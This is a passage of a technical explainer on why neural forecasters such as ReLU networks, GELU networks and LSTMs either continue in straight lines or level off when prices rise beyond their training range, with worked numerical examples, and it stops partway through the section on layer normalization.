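# Neural forecasters and prices outside their training range

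## Price series, training splits and values outside the training range

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's later values from its earlier ones. A common tool is the neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. These networks are often used to forecast prices, which are difficult because many rise over the years. A network trained on the early part of such a series must later handle prices higher than any in its examples.

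The level of a series is its value at a given time, such as a share price of 400, as distinct from its changes. The training range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the training data, and an out-of-range value lies outside it. A network's output for out-of-range values depends on its internal functions and on how its developer transforms the prices beforehand.

### How a network becomes a forecaster

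A forecaster takes a run of recent values, the look-back window, and predicts the values for a number of future steps, the horizon. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write it as a function that takes L numbers and returns H numbers. The developer creates examples by moving along the series one step at a time and pairing each run of L consecutive prices, the input, with the H prices that follow, the correct answer. With a look-back window of five days and a horizon of one, a series of 1,000 prices yields 995 pairs.

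Training then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, usually the mean squared error. This is the average of (y − ŷ)² over all training pairs, where y is the true price and ŷ is the forecast. Because errors are squared, one error of 10 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 1. The ideal forecast under this loss is the mean of the possible outcomes, given the input. The loss contains no term for inputs that are absent from the training pairs, so training does not directly constrain the function's output for those inputs.

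Developers split their data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for measuring the chosen version. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, did this for the daily closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used the last tenth of the training period as validation data, both to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. Because developers use the validation score to make these choices, it tends to overstate the chosen version's accuracy, and the test set gives a more reliable estimate. If the validation set is full of out-of-range prices, developers will also end up choosing the version that extrapolates best, even if another is more accurate inside the training range.

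### Splitting by date

In forecasting, the training, validation and test sets normally follow one another in time. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), for example, uses the first 70% of samples for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing, and never shuffles them.

If each price in a series exceeds all earlier ones, this split puts every validation price above the highest training price, wherever the developer makes the cut. Real markets also fall, so the two sets often overlap somewhat, but a long rise still puts much of the later data outside the training range. Sitaula and Opitz's training data ended around September 2021, with the index near 4,500. Their test data ran to July 2025, by which time the index had passed 6,000. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and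 Bergmeir (2022) illustrated the difficulty with a plot of a steadily climbing series, where machine-learning models given the raw values had very little capacity to predict beyond the training range.

Shuffling the dates before the split would remove the difference, because both sets would then contain prices from the whole range. The validation score would look much better, but it would be useless as a guide to real forecasting, because the training set would include prices from after the validation dates. If the target of one validation pair is the price on a certain Wednesday, a five-day look-back window makes that price an input in up to five other pairs. Most of those pairs would fall into the training set, along with the prices of the Tuesday before and the Thursday after, so the model would only have to fill in a missing day between known neighbours.

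How the data are split can greatly change a model's score. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from about 3.88 million records, one per second. They measured accuracy with R-squared, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean of the test data. Random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, scored 0.99 and 0.98 after a random split. After a chronological split of the same records, they scored −0.36 and −0.10, while the penalised linear models improved. The size of the drop is specific to one ship, second-by-second data and tree models, but a random split can inflate scores wherever neighbouring values resemble each other, as daily prices do.

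Data can also leak when the series is split by date. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examines pipelines that cut the series into overlapping windows before dividing them, so that windows near the boundary bring later values into the training set. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing or rescaling the whole series before dividing it has a similar result.

As an exception to the rule against shuffling, random splits are valid for a purely autoregressive model, one whose only inputs are a fixed number of past values, if its errors show no remaining correlation over time. On a rising series, however, a random split would still test the model within the range of prices it had trained on, when the developer needs to know how it performs above that range.

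### Two scaling formulas and a worked example

Networks train more easily on small numbers centred near zero, so developers rescale prices first. Dataset-wide scaling usually uses one of two formulas, with constants that the developer computes once from the training data.

Standard scaling subtracts the training mean μ and divides by the training standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Min-max scaling uses the lowest training value m and the highest, M:

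u = (x − m) / (M − m)

The second formula maps the training range onto the interval from 0 to 1, but later values can fall outside that interval. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn's *MinMaxScaler*, a standard Python tool, the training values run from −1 to 1 and a new value of 2 becomes 1.5.

Take a series whose training prices run from 10 to 90, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and whose validation prices run from 150 to 400, with a mean of 275. (A real price would usually pass through the stretch from 90 to 150 on its way up. The example omits it to keep the two ranges apart.)

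| | Price | Standard scaling | Min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training price | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Training mean | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest training price | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| Lowest validation price | 150 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Validation mean | 275 | 11.25 | 3.3125 |
| Highest validation price | 400 | 17.5 | 4.875 |

Both formulas subtract one constant and divide by another, which preserves the ratio between any two distances. The gap between the sets, from 90 to 150, is three quarters as wide as the training range in the original prices and in both scaled columns, so scaling does not close it. The outputs have the same problem as the inputs. To forecast a price of 400 under standard scaling, the network must output 17.5, although its training targets never went above 2.

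Neither computing the scaling constants from the whole series nor clipping the scaled values solves the problem. With constants from the whole series, min-max scaling puts every price between 0 and 1, but the training prices run from 0 to about 0.21 and the validation prices from about 0.36 to 1. The validation prices are still outside the training range, and this method also leaks the future maximum into the training inputs. Clipping replaces every scaled value above 1 with 1, so prices of 150 and 400 become identical to each other and to 90. scikit-learn offers clipping as an option, with a warning that it does not prevent a shift between training and test data and can distort the test data.

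Berthelier and colleagues conclude that standard scaling cannot handle such shifts, because the training mean and standard deviation no longer match the data when the forecaster is in use. Per-window normalization avoids this by computing a new mean and standard deviation from each look-back window.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Price data can shift in two ways between the training and validation periods. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the look-back window X changes, but P(Y | X), the conditional distribution of the prices Y that follow it, stays the same. In a conditional shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same window is likely to be followed by different prices. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists recalibrated sensors and seasonal swings as typical causes of covariate shift, and outside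 interventions and regime changes as typical causes of conditional shift. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) calls covariate shift "temporal shift" and conditional shift "concept drift".

A price rise can cause covariate shift without changing the rule that links each price to the next. This happens if each month's price equals the previous one plus a random percentage drawn from a fixed distribution. Long records of share prices come fairly close to this. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, examined monthly S&P 500 data from 1950 to 2009. The monthly changes in index points grew much larger as the index rose, but the percentage changes kept a roughly steady spread, with a mean of 0.57% and a standard deviation of 4.2%. At the example's prices of 50 and 275, a 4.2% move is 2.1 and about 11.6 respectively. Errors in price units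 should therefore grow with the price level, even for a forecaster that has the rule exactly right.

Conditional shift occurs if the rule also changes. For instance, rises might tend to continue while a share is cheap and little traded, but reverse once it is expensive and popular. Nau's record contains milder changes of this kind, with fast growth in the 1950s, stagnation in the 1970s and some periods of unusually high volatility. Because a market can change during a long rise, the two shifts are likely to occur together more often than either occurs alone.

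When the two price ranges do not overlap, the data cannot distinguish the two cases. Detecting a conditional shift requires comparing what followed similar windows in the two periods, but no window from the first period has a counterpart at the same level in the second. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) states formally that the data determine the relation of Y to X only on the support of X, the region where inputs occur. Inference outside that region requires an added assumption about how the relation continues. The assumption may be a fixed formula such as a straight line, a property such as periodicity, or knowledge of the mechanism that generates the data.

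Pfister and Bühlmann propose the fairly weak assumption that the function's slope beyond the data stays within the range of slopes it has within the data. Suppose that the average next price, as a function of the current price, has slopes ranging from 0.9 to 1.1 within the training range and equals 90 at a current price of 90. If the slope stays within those limits at higher prices, the average next price must lie between 144 and 156 when the current price is 150, and between 369 and 431 when it is 400. The bounds widen with distance from the data, and they hold only if the assumption does. Every neural forecaster also extends its learned function above the training range in a particular way, whether or not its developer chose it.

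### Why reweighting the training examples fails

Statisticians have a usual correction for covariate shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the formulation of the problem to a paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. The correction, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each training example by a ratio:

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the training data)

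Training examples that are rare in the training data but common in the new data receive larger weights. If most training prices lay between 20 and 40 and the new prices between 60 and 80, the few training examples between 60 and 80 would receive large weights, and the network would fit them more closely. On average, the weighted training loss equals the loss on the new data.

That equality holds only if the training data cover the new data. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for classifiers. If the training support contains the test support, the weighted loss matches the true expected loss. If part of the test support lies outside, the weighted loss is too small for every classifier because it omits the loss on that part. In a toy problem with training points in two squares of a two-by-two grid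 and test points in all four, importance weighting worked for one arrangement of the classes and failed completely for another.

The worked example is more extreme because the ranges share no price. No validation price lies between 10 and 90, so the numerator, and therefore the weight, is zero for every training example. The weighted loss is then zero for every network, so training cannot reduce it. At a price of 275, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. A softened version in the survey raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, but zero to any positive power is still zero, and a power of exactly 0 restores ordinary unweighted training.

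Fang and colleagues fix this by adding the validation examples that lie outside the training support to the training data. For a price series, this means training on some of the high prices, which a developer can do only after those prices have occurred.

### The random walk and the persistence forecast

A bad validation score means little until one knows what score was possible. For daily prices the natural yardstick comes from the random walk, a model in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step:

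y(t+1) = y(t) + ε(t)

If the steps ε have a mean of zero and are independent of the past, tomorrow's expected price is today's price, so today's price is the best forecast under squared error. This is called the persistence, or naive, forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no method can predict a true random walk better than this, and that any apparent improvement is luck. Today's price is also the best forecast for later steps, but its typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a forecast four days ahead has twice the typical error of a forecast for tomorrow.

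Actual prices may drift upward, which a persistence forecast leaves out, but the drift over a single day is tiny compared with the daily variation. Nau took 2,669 daily values of the dollar–euro exchange rate from 1999 to 2009 and found a mean daily change of 0.0000887 and a standard deviation about 87 times as large, at 0.00775. Knowing the drift exactly would have cut the mean squared error by about one part in 7,600. Larger regularities tend not to last in a speculative market. If a simple model could predict tomorrow's rise, traders would buy today and the price would rise today instead. For such reasons, forecasters often treat the naive forecast as the optimal benchmark for financial series, as *Movement Prediction-Adjusted Naive Forecast* (2024) notes.

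In Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 benchmark, persistence, a rule with no weights, had a root mean squared error of 53.16 index points over 966 test days. Five linear models had errors between 54.63 and 55.19. Sitaula and Opitz also tested recurrent networks, which process a window one day at a time while carrying an internal state forward, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a variant with gates that control what the state retains. They trained each of 24 network configurations 30 times, and the best configuration had an average error of 53.97. The difference between persistence and the averaged forecasts of ten networks was not statistically significant.

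Other measures can hide such a tie. Persistence had a correlation of 0.9973 with the true prices, and every model came within 0.001 of that, because any forecast close to yesterday's price will track a wandering series. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that smoothing the test prices and reporting only the best of many runs can together lower the published error from about 55 points to about 34. Without a persistence score for comparison, a reader could not tell that the error had been lowered this way.

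Persistence has no training range either. At a price of 400 it forecasts 400, whatever came before. If a network's forecasts stayed near its training maximum of 90, its error would be hundreds of points larger. But out-of-range prices do not ruin every network's forecasts. In the S&P 500 benchmark, the index rose to about a third above its level at the end of training, yet the average error of every network configuration stayed within 11% of persistence's.

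## Why some networks continue in a straight line beyond their data

A network's forecast for an out-of-range price depends largely on its activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0 (ReLU(x) = max(0, x)). The output of a network of these units is made of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces continue indefinitely. The network can therefore forecast a price near 400 after training on prices up to 90, if its last piece has nearly the right slope.

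### Regions and the last breakpoint

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant and applies the activation function to the sum. A feedforward network arranges its units in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs as inputs. Consider a very small one, with today's price x as its only input and two ReLU units between input and output:

f(x) = 10 + 1.02 · max(0, x − 10) − 0.04 · max(0, x − 30)

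Below a price of 10, both units output 0 and the forecast is 10. Between 10 and 30, one unit is active and the forecast has a slope of 1.02. Above 30, both are active and the slope is 1.02 − 0.04 = 0.98. Over the example's training prices of 10 to 90, these forecasts stay within 0.8 of persistence. The network has no breakpoint above 30, so the slope is still 0.98 at 90, at 400 and at any higher price.

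With a look-back window of five days, the input is a point in five-dimensional space, and each breakpoint becomes a boundary that cuts through this space. The boundaries divide it into regions, and within region i the network applies a single linear map:

f(x) = W_i x + b_i

Here x is the window, W_i holds the slopes and b_i is a constant. Each region is convex, so a straight path that leaves it never returns. A network with finitely many units has finitely many regions, so a straight path away from the data must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on, the forecast follows one straight line. Adding layers creates more regions, but still finitely many.

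Training moves the breakpoints to places where they reduce the loss. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the parabola x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve ReLU units. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the breakpoints were better placed. Outside the training range there are no examples, so a bend there does not reduce the loss. A network can therefore fit a curve with many short straight pieces inside the range and continue it with one long straight piece outside.

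### What the architecture leaves open

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that every ReLU network becomes linear far from the origin, whatever its depth, width and weights. For each direction u in the input space there are slopes W_u and a constant b_u such that

f(zu) − (z W_u u + b_u) → 0 as z → ∞

The proof uses only the shape of the activation function at very large positive and negative inputs, so it also applies to activation functions that approach the ReLU there, such as the smooth function Swish.

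The theorem does not determine the slope. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, proved that for any finite set of training points with one input, some ReLU network passes through all of them and is constant on either side. Such a network would fit every training price in the example perfectly but give the same forecast for 150 as for 400. Other ReLU networks pass through the same points and end with a slope of 1 or 3, so the data alone do not determine which slope is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine curve, which a polynomial can match closely between −π and π but diverges from outside that range.

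Hong and Kratsios also bound the error outside the training range. If the slope of the true rule never exceeds L, a suitable ReLU network has an error of at most about L times the distance from the range. For persistence, L is 1. A price of 400 is 310 above the highest training price, so the bound there is about 310, and the flat network's error is also 310.

### What training adds

Many ReLU networks fit the same data, so the slope a developer gets depends on the training procedure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, analysed this for networks with two layers of weights, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. They assumed the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and is trained in infinitesimal steps.

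In this regime, training a network is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that forecasts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. If K(x, x′) is the similarity of two inputs and y is the list of correct answers, the trained network computes

f(x) = (K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ)) · K_train⁻¹ · y

where K_train contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs. Many functions fit the training data exactly, and this formula selects the one with the smallest norm, a measure of a function's size. Training thus settles on one continuation outside the data, even though the data alone allow infinitely many.

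Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues describes that continuation. Let v be a direction from the origin and t the distance travelled along it. As t grows, the slope between two points on this path approaches a constant:

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v for any h > 0

The slope is within ε of its limit β_v once t is on the order of 1/ε, so halving ε requires about twice the distance. This limit depends on the training data and the direction.

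An infinitely wide network has infinitely many breakpoints, so the argument from finitely many regions does not apply. The proof instead relies on the share of units that have yet to switch on or off. Far from the origin, the weighted input outweighs the constant that each unit adds, so this share shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. If the only input is one price under standard scaling, and the units' weights and constants come from a standard normal distribution, about 15% of the units have breakpoints above 2, the scaled value of the highest training price. About 2% have breakpoints above 17.5, the scaled value of 400.

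The position of the origin can affect how a network extrapolates. Standard scaling places the origin at the training mean, while for raw prices it is a price of zero, below the whole training range. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, notes that shifting all inputs by a constant changes how the kernel represents them, and finds that extrapolation close to the origin can be quadratic instead of linear. Subtracting the training mean can therefore change the function a network learns, as well as the units of measurement.

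Real networks are finite, and the theorem gives no distance at which their forecasts become straight. Xu and colleagues measured how straight the forecasts were for networks of two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, in more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions, collected 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. According to the appendix, more than 96% of the fits had an R-squared above 0.99, although the main text gives this result for all of them. This is a high threshold, since a straight line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 has an R-squared of only about 0.96. Most of the networks' forecasts were therefore close to straight as soon as they left the training data.

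A network that continues in a straight line will be wrong when the target is curved. Xu and colleagues trained networks on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. The training inputs were no larger than 1, and the test inputs were as large as 10. The networks generally failed on all three types of function. They did better on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which follows a straight line in every direction from the origin, but only with suitable settings. The validation data came from the same range as the training data, so a good validation score was not evidence that a network would extrapolate well.

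### When a linear rule carries over

Xu and colleagues also proved (Theorem 2) that, under the same idealised training as before, a network converges to a linear target, g(x) = βᵀx, everywhere inside and outside the training range as the number of examples grows. The theorem assumes that the training data cover all directions, meaning that the region the training inputs come from contains a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin, whose distance from it doesn't matter. A cube around the origin meets this condition.

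In their experiments, training inputs ran from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10, and test inputs went as far as 50. The errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when the researchers fixed one input at 0.1 or restricted some inputs to positive values.

Persistence is a linear rule. For a five-day window, it gives the latest price a weight of 1 and the other four a weight of 0. Xu and colleagues did not test price windows, so whether these meet the theorem's condition has to be inferred. Raw prices fail it, because five positive numbers cover only one of the 32 possible sign combinations. Min-max scaled prices also fail it, because scaling turns the training prices into numbers from 0 to 1.

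Standard scaling produces both positive and negative values, but prices on neighbouring days are similar, so nearly all windows lie close to the diagonal on which all five values are equal. A window in the direction (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), which is far from this diagonal, has prices that alternate above and below the training mean, for example between 50.5 and 49.5. Such windows may occur while the price is near its mean, so a long record could formally satisfy the condition. But the theorem does not give the number of examples this would take, and it assumes targets that follow the linear rule exactly, whereas real price changes have a large random part.

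A network can still continue in a straight line when its training data fail the condition, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The test of the restricted networks in Xu and colleagues' work was also harder than a price forecaster's, because the test inputs lay in all directions, including those missing from the training data. A rising price moves the forecaster's input window outward along the diagonal, where most of the training windows lie.

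On the diagonal, where all five prices are close to x, the forecast rises by the sum of the outermost linear map's weights, w₁ + … + w₅, for each unit of x. The weights sum to 1 for both persistence and the average of the last five prices. A network whose weights sum to about 1 could divide them quite wrongly between the days and still forecast about 400 at a price of 400.

An older experiment shows that a network able to represent persistence may still fail to learn it. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks to return the number they received, which is persistence with a one-day window. Each network had three hidden layers of eight units. The researchers trained the networks on numbers between −5 and 5, tested them on numbers between −20 and 20, and averaged the errors of 100 networks for each activation function. The error grew steeply outside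 the training range with every nonlinear activation function, though less steeply with those that stayed nearly linear.

The training numbers covered both directions from the origin, so missing directions cannot explain this result. Width might explain it, because the networks of Xu and colleagues had at least 64 units per layer and were closer to the infinite width the theorem assumes. But the two experiments also differed in their training and error measures. Trask and colleagues had better results with no activation function. On sums of numbers from outside the training range, a purely linear model had an error of 0.0, on a scale where an untrained network scores 100, while the best standard nonlinear network scored 42.6.

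### How a small slope error grows with the price

Suppose that a network has learned persistence almost correctly, with a slope s slightly different from 1. A straight line fitted by least squares passes through the mean of the inputs and the mean of the targets. For forecasts one day ahead, both are almost equal to the training mean μ, so the forecast is

ŷ = μ + s(x − μ)

The persistence forecast is x. The network's bias, meaning the amount by which it falls short of persistence, is therefore

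x − ŷ = (x − μ) − s(x − μ) = (1 − s)(x − μ)

The bias is (1 − s) times the distance from the training mean. With the example's mean of 50 and a slope of 0.98, which is also the slope of the two-unit network above, the forecasts are:

| Price | Forecast | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 | 89.2 | 0.8 | 0.9% |
| 150 | 148 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 275 | 270.5 | 4.5 | 1.6% |
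| 400 | 393 | 7 | 1.8% |

Standard scaling does not change the forecast. The price of 400 becomes 17.5, the network returns 0.98 × 17.5 = 17.15, and reversing the scaling gives 393 again.

The shortfall grows without limit in price units, but as a share of the price it can never exceed 1 − s, which is 2% here. How much this matters depends on the size of ordinary price moves. If the typical daily move is 2% of the price, the slope error raises the root mean squared error by about 7% over the training prices and by about 33% at a price of 400. A developer might overlook or accept the 7% increase in training. At 400, the same network would clearly be less accurate than persistence, though still far more accurate than a network whose forecasts stayed near 90.

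Beyond the data, a network with many pieces follows the slope of its last piece, which only the training examples on that piece determine directly. Suppose the last breakpoint is at 80 and 60 training prices are spread evenly between 80 and 90. With daily moves of 2%, the standard error of a slope fitted to those 60 examples alone is about 0.08, enough to shift the forecast at 400 by about 24 in either direction. In a real network, each piece joins its neighbours, which makes its slope vary somewhat less. Even so, a flexible network can fit the training data better than a single straight line and still have a less accurate slope at the edge.

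The error grows further in forecasters that predict one day ahead and then use each prediction as the input for the next day. After h such steps, the forecast is μ + sʰ(x − μ). With a slope of 0.98, the forecast 20 days ahead from a price of 400 is about 284, because 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. The network therefore predicts a fall of more than a quarter in 20 days, even though its one-day forecasts looked reasonable.

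### Curved targets and misleading error bars

Some forecasting rules are curved even when the price moves simply. For instance, if a developer uses the date as an input, steady percentage growth is an exponential curve, and a ReLU network will eventually fall behind it because the network continues in a straight line.

Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, demonstrated the problem with a parabola. They trained a network with eight ReLU units on 80 points of y = x² between 0 and 1 and validated it on another 20 points from the same range. The mean squared error was about 0.00005 on the training points and very similar on the validation points. Beyond x = 1, the network continued in a straight line and soon left the parabola. For comparison, the parabola's tangent at x = 1 reaches 3 at x = 2, where the parabola itself reaches 4.

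Pastore and Carnini then gave the same network both x and x² as inputs, and its predictions between 1 and 2 improved greatly. The target is linear in x², so continuing in a straight line is now correct. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' networks predicted the motion of simulated stars much better at unfamiliar masses and distances when one input already contained the nonlinear part of the law of gravity. In both cases the researchers knew the right formula beforehand, but nobody knows the right formula for share prices.

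Error bars gave only limited warning. Pastore and Carnini trained 100 networks on different random selections of the data and used the band containing 68% of their predictions as the error bar. The band widened beyond 1, but the true parabola stayed inside it only up to about 1.25. A second method, which switched off one unit at random for each prediction, failed at about the same point.

Rocha and colleagues saw a more extreme case with a target that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. Outside the training range, the disagreement among their ReLU networks was only 9% of the actual error, because all the networks continued in similar straight lines. A developer who trains ten ReLU forecasters should therefore not take their agreement at a price of 400 as evidence that they are right.

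### Must a network represent the rule exactly?

Rocha and colleagues repeated the parabola test with several activation functions. They trained networks of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3 and evaluated them between −6 and 6. All the networks fitted the parabola almost exactly within the training range and departed from it immediately outside. The ReLU network continued in a straight line at its last slope. A line that continued from x = 3 at the parabola's slope there, which is 6, would reach 27 at x = 6, where the parabola reaches 36.

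A network of GELU units also continued along sloping, nearly straight lines on both sides of its training data. GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A single GELU unit approaches a sloping line on one side and zero on the other, and the sign of its input weight determines which side has the slope. Of the trained network's 64 units, the 34 with positive input weights produced a final slope of 5.50 on the right, and the 30 with negative weights produced a final slope of −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, while the parabola is at 40,000. Across several widths and random starts, 14 of 15 networks continued along sloping lines on both sides.

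The algebra behind this is exact. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, a GELU unit computes xΦ(x), and adding two units with opposite input weights gives

xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x · erf(x/√2)

The error function erf approaches 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones, so the sum approaches |x| on both sides. GELU also approaches the ReLU at both ends, so the theorem of Ziyin and colleagues should apply to it. A GELU forecaster can therefore also continue a rising price upwards, subject to the same slope errors.

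Rocha and colleagues argue from these and other cases that a model generalises outside its training data only if it executes a representation with the same structure as the mechanism that generated the data. For this, the network must be able to represent the rule exactly, and the training data must be sufficient to determine which of the network's possible functions is the right one. A ReLU network can continue |x| correctly because the function consists of two straight pieces and the corner between them lies inside the training range. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not learn all fifty from training data that covers only three.

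Rocha and colleagues argue for the criterion but state that they have not proved it. They derive mathematically only the GELU identity, the smallest error with which straight pieces can follow a curve, and a bound on how errors build up when fitted models feed into one another. They also limit the straight-line account to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers. They name results that would refute the criterion, such as a fitted network that exactly matches a curved mechanism on test data chosen to defeat it. Xu and colleagues' experiments with other activation functions fit the criterion fairly well. Two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones, whose outputs are higher-degree polynomials, did not.

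Exactness is a stricter standard than price forecasting needs. A network with a slope of 0.98 fails the criterion because it does not represent persistence exactly, yet its one-day forecasts are never below those of persistence by more than 2% of the price. The condition that the data must reveal the rule is a bigger problem. In the earlier example of conditional shift, rises continue while a share is cheap but reverse once it is expensive. A ReLU network trained only on the low prices would predict that rises continue at high prices too.

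## Why other networks level off beyond their data

A ReLU network can continue in a straight line because the output of a ReLU unit can grow without limit. Other networks contain units whose outputs stay between fixed limits. As the price rises, the output of such a unit approaches its limit and almost stops changing, so the forecast levels off too. This effect is called saturation, and it happens in LSTMs, which process the look-back window one day at a time.

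### Inside an LSTM cell

After each day, an LSTM passes on two lists of numbers. The cell state c is its long-term memory, and it computes the forecast from the hidden state h. Two S-shaped curves limit what passes between c and h. The sigmoid σ always returns a number between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always returns one between −1 and 1.

*Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory* (2019) gives the full equations, including a linear output layer. In the usual notation, they are:

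f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1} + b_c)

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

ŷ = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here x_t is the day's scaled price. Training sets the weights (W, U and w) and the constants b. The forget gate f is the share of the old cell state that the network keeps. The candidate g is the new information, and the input gate i is the share of it that enters the cell state. The output gate o is the share of the compressed cell state that enters the hidden state.

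The ceiling follows from the last two equations. Each hidden value is a number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, as *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) notes in one of its proofs, so it also lies between −1 and 1. The forecast therefore cannot move further from its bias b than the sum of the absolute output weights:

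|ŷ − b| ≤ |w₁| + … + |wₙ|

An LSTM with ten hidden units, output weights of size 0.5 and a bias of zero cannot output a scaled value above 5, the sum of the weights' sizes. In the worked example, where the training prices have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, this limits its forecasts to a price of 50 + 5 × 20 = 150, whatever its window contains. The network can fit the highest training price, a scaled value of 2, with hidden values of only 0.4. To forecast 400, a scaled value of 17.5, it would need output weights larger than 1.75, but no training example requires weights of that size.

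The cell state c can grow well beyond 1, because each day's contribution is added to what remains from earlier ones. For bounded weights and inputs, *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) proves that its size is at most 1/(1 − f), where f is the largest value of the forget gate. If f is 0.9, this limit is 10. However, the forecast depends on tanh(c), so most of this growth has little effect on it. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes the same problem in LSTMs trained to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, a task that requires counting. The cell state could hold a growing count, but the hidden state reached its limits too early to maintain the count.

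### Why forecasts flatten before the ceiling

The slope of tanh(c) is 1 − tanh²(c), which is 1 at c = 0 but only 0.19 where the curve reaches 0.9. Suppose that in the ten-unit network every output gate is fully open and every cell state is one fifth of the latest scaled price z. The forecast is then 5 · tanh(z/5), which has a slope of 1 at the training mean, as a persistence forecast does.

| Price | Forecast | Rise in forecast per unit rise in price |
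|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 88.0 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 126.2 | 0.42 |
| 275 | 147.8 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 149.8 | 0.004 |

When the price is 150, the forecast is already 24 below it, even though the forecast's ceiling is also 150. A real LSTM can flatten even sooner, because the candidate g also levels off and the gates respond to the price. For example, if a unit's input gate is σ(2 − 0.4z), 77% of the candidate enters the cell state at a price of 90, but less than 1% does at a price of 400.

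Hydrologists, who use LSTMs to predict river flow from rainfall, have studied this levelling off most closely. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, calculated the theoretical limit of such networks and identified saturation as a reason they underestimate floods. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs with 64 hidden units on 196 Swiss catchments (the areas that drain into a river). The limit was 73 millimetres of flow per day, although the training data contained a value of 183. An LSTM's limit can therefore lie inside its training range. One likely reason is that such floods are too rare to affect the average training loss much.

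Baste and colleagues also replaced the rainfall on 201 very wet days with estimates of the rain expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the rainfall increased, the LSTM's predicted flow rose by less and less. A hybrid of an LSTM and a conventional hydrological model did not show this flattening. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated when the magnitude of tanh(c) reached 0.9. Not all of the LSTM's units reached this threshold, and many stayed below it in one-day storms. Saturation was therefore only part of the cause, and the gates were also keeping information about the extreme rain out of the cell state.

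More hidden units and a larger, more varied training set reduced the problem but did not reliably solve it. The experiment changed only the rainfall, so some of its weather combinations may have been unnatural. Still, the gates and the ceiling work the same way when the input is a price.

### Layer normalization

A network of ReLU units can also level off if it contains layer normalization, a standard component of transformers. This operation takes the values a₁, …, aₙ that a layer computes for one input and rescales them:

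ã_j = (a_j − m) / s

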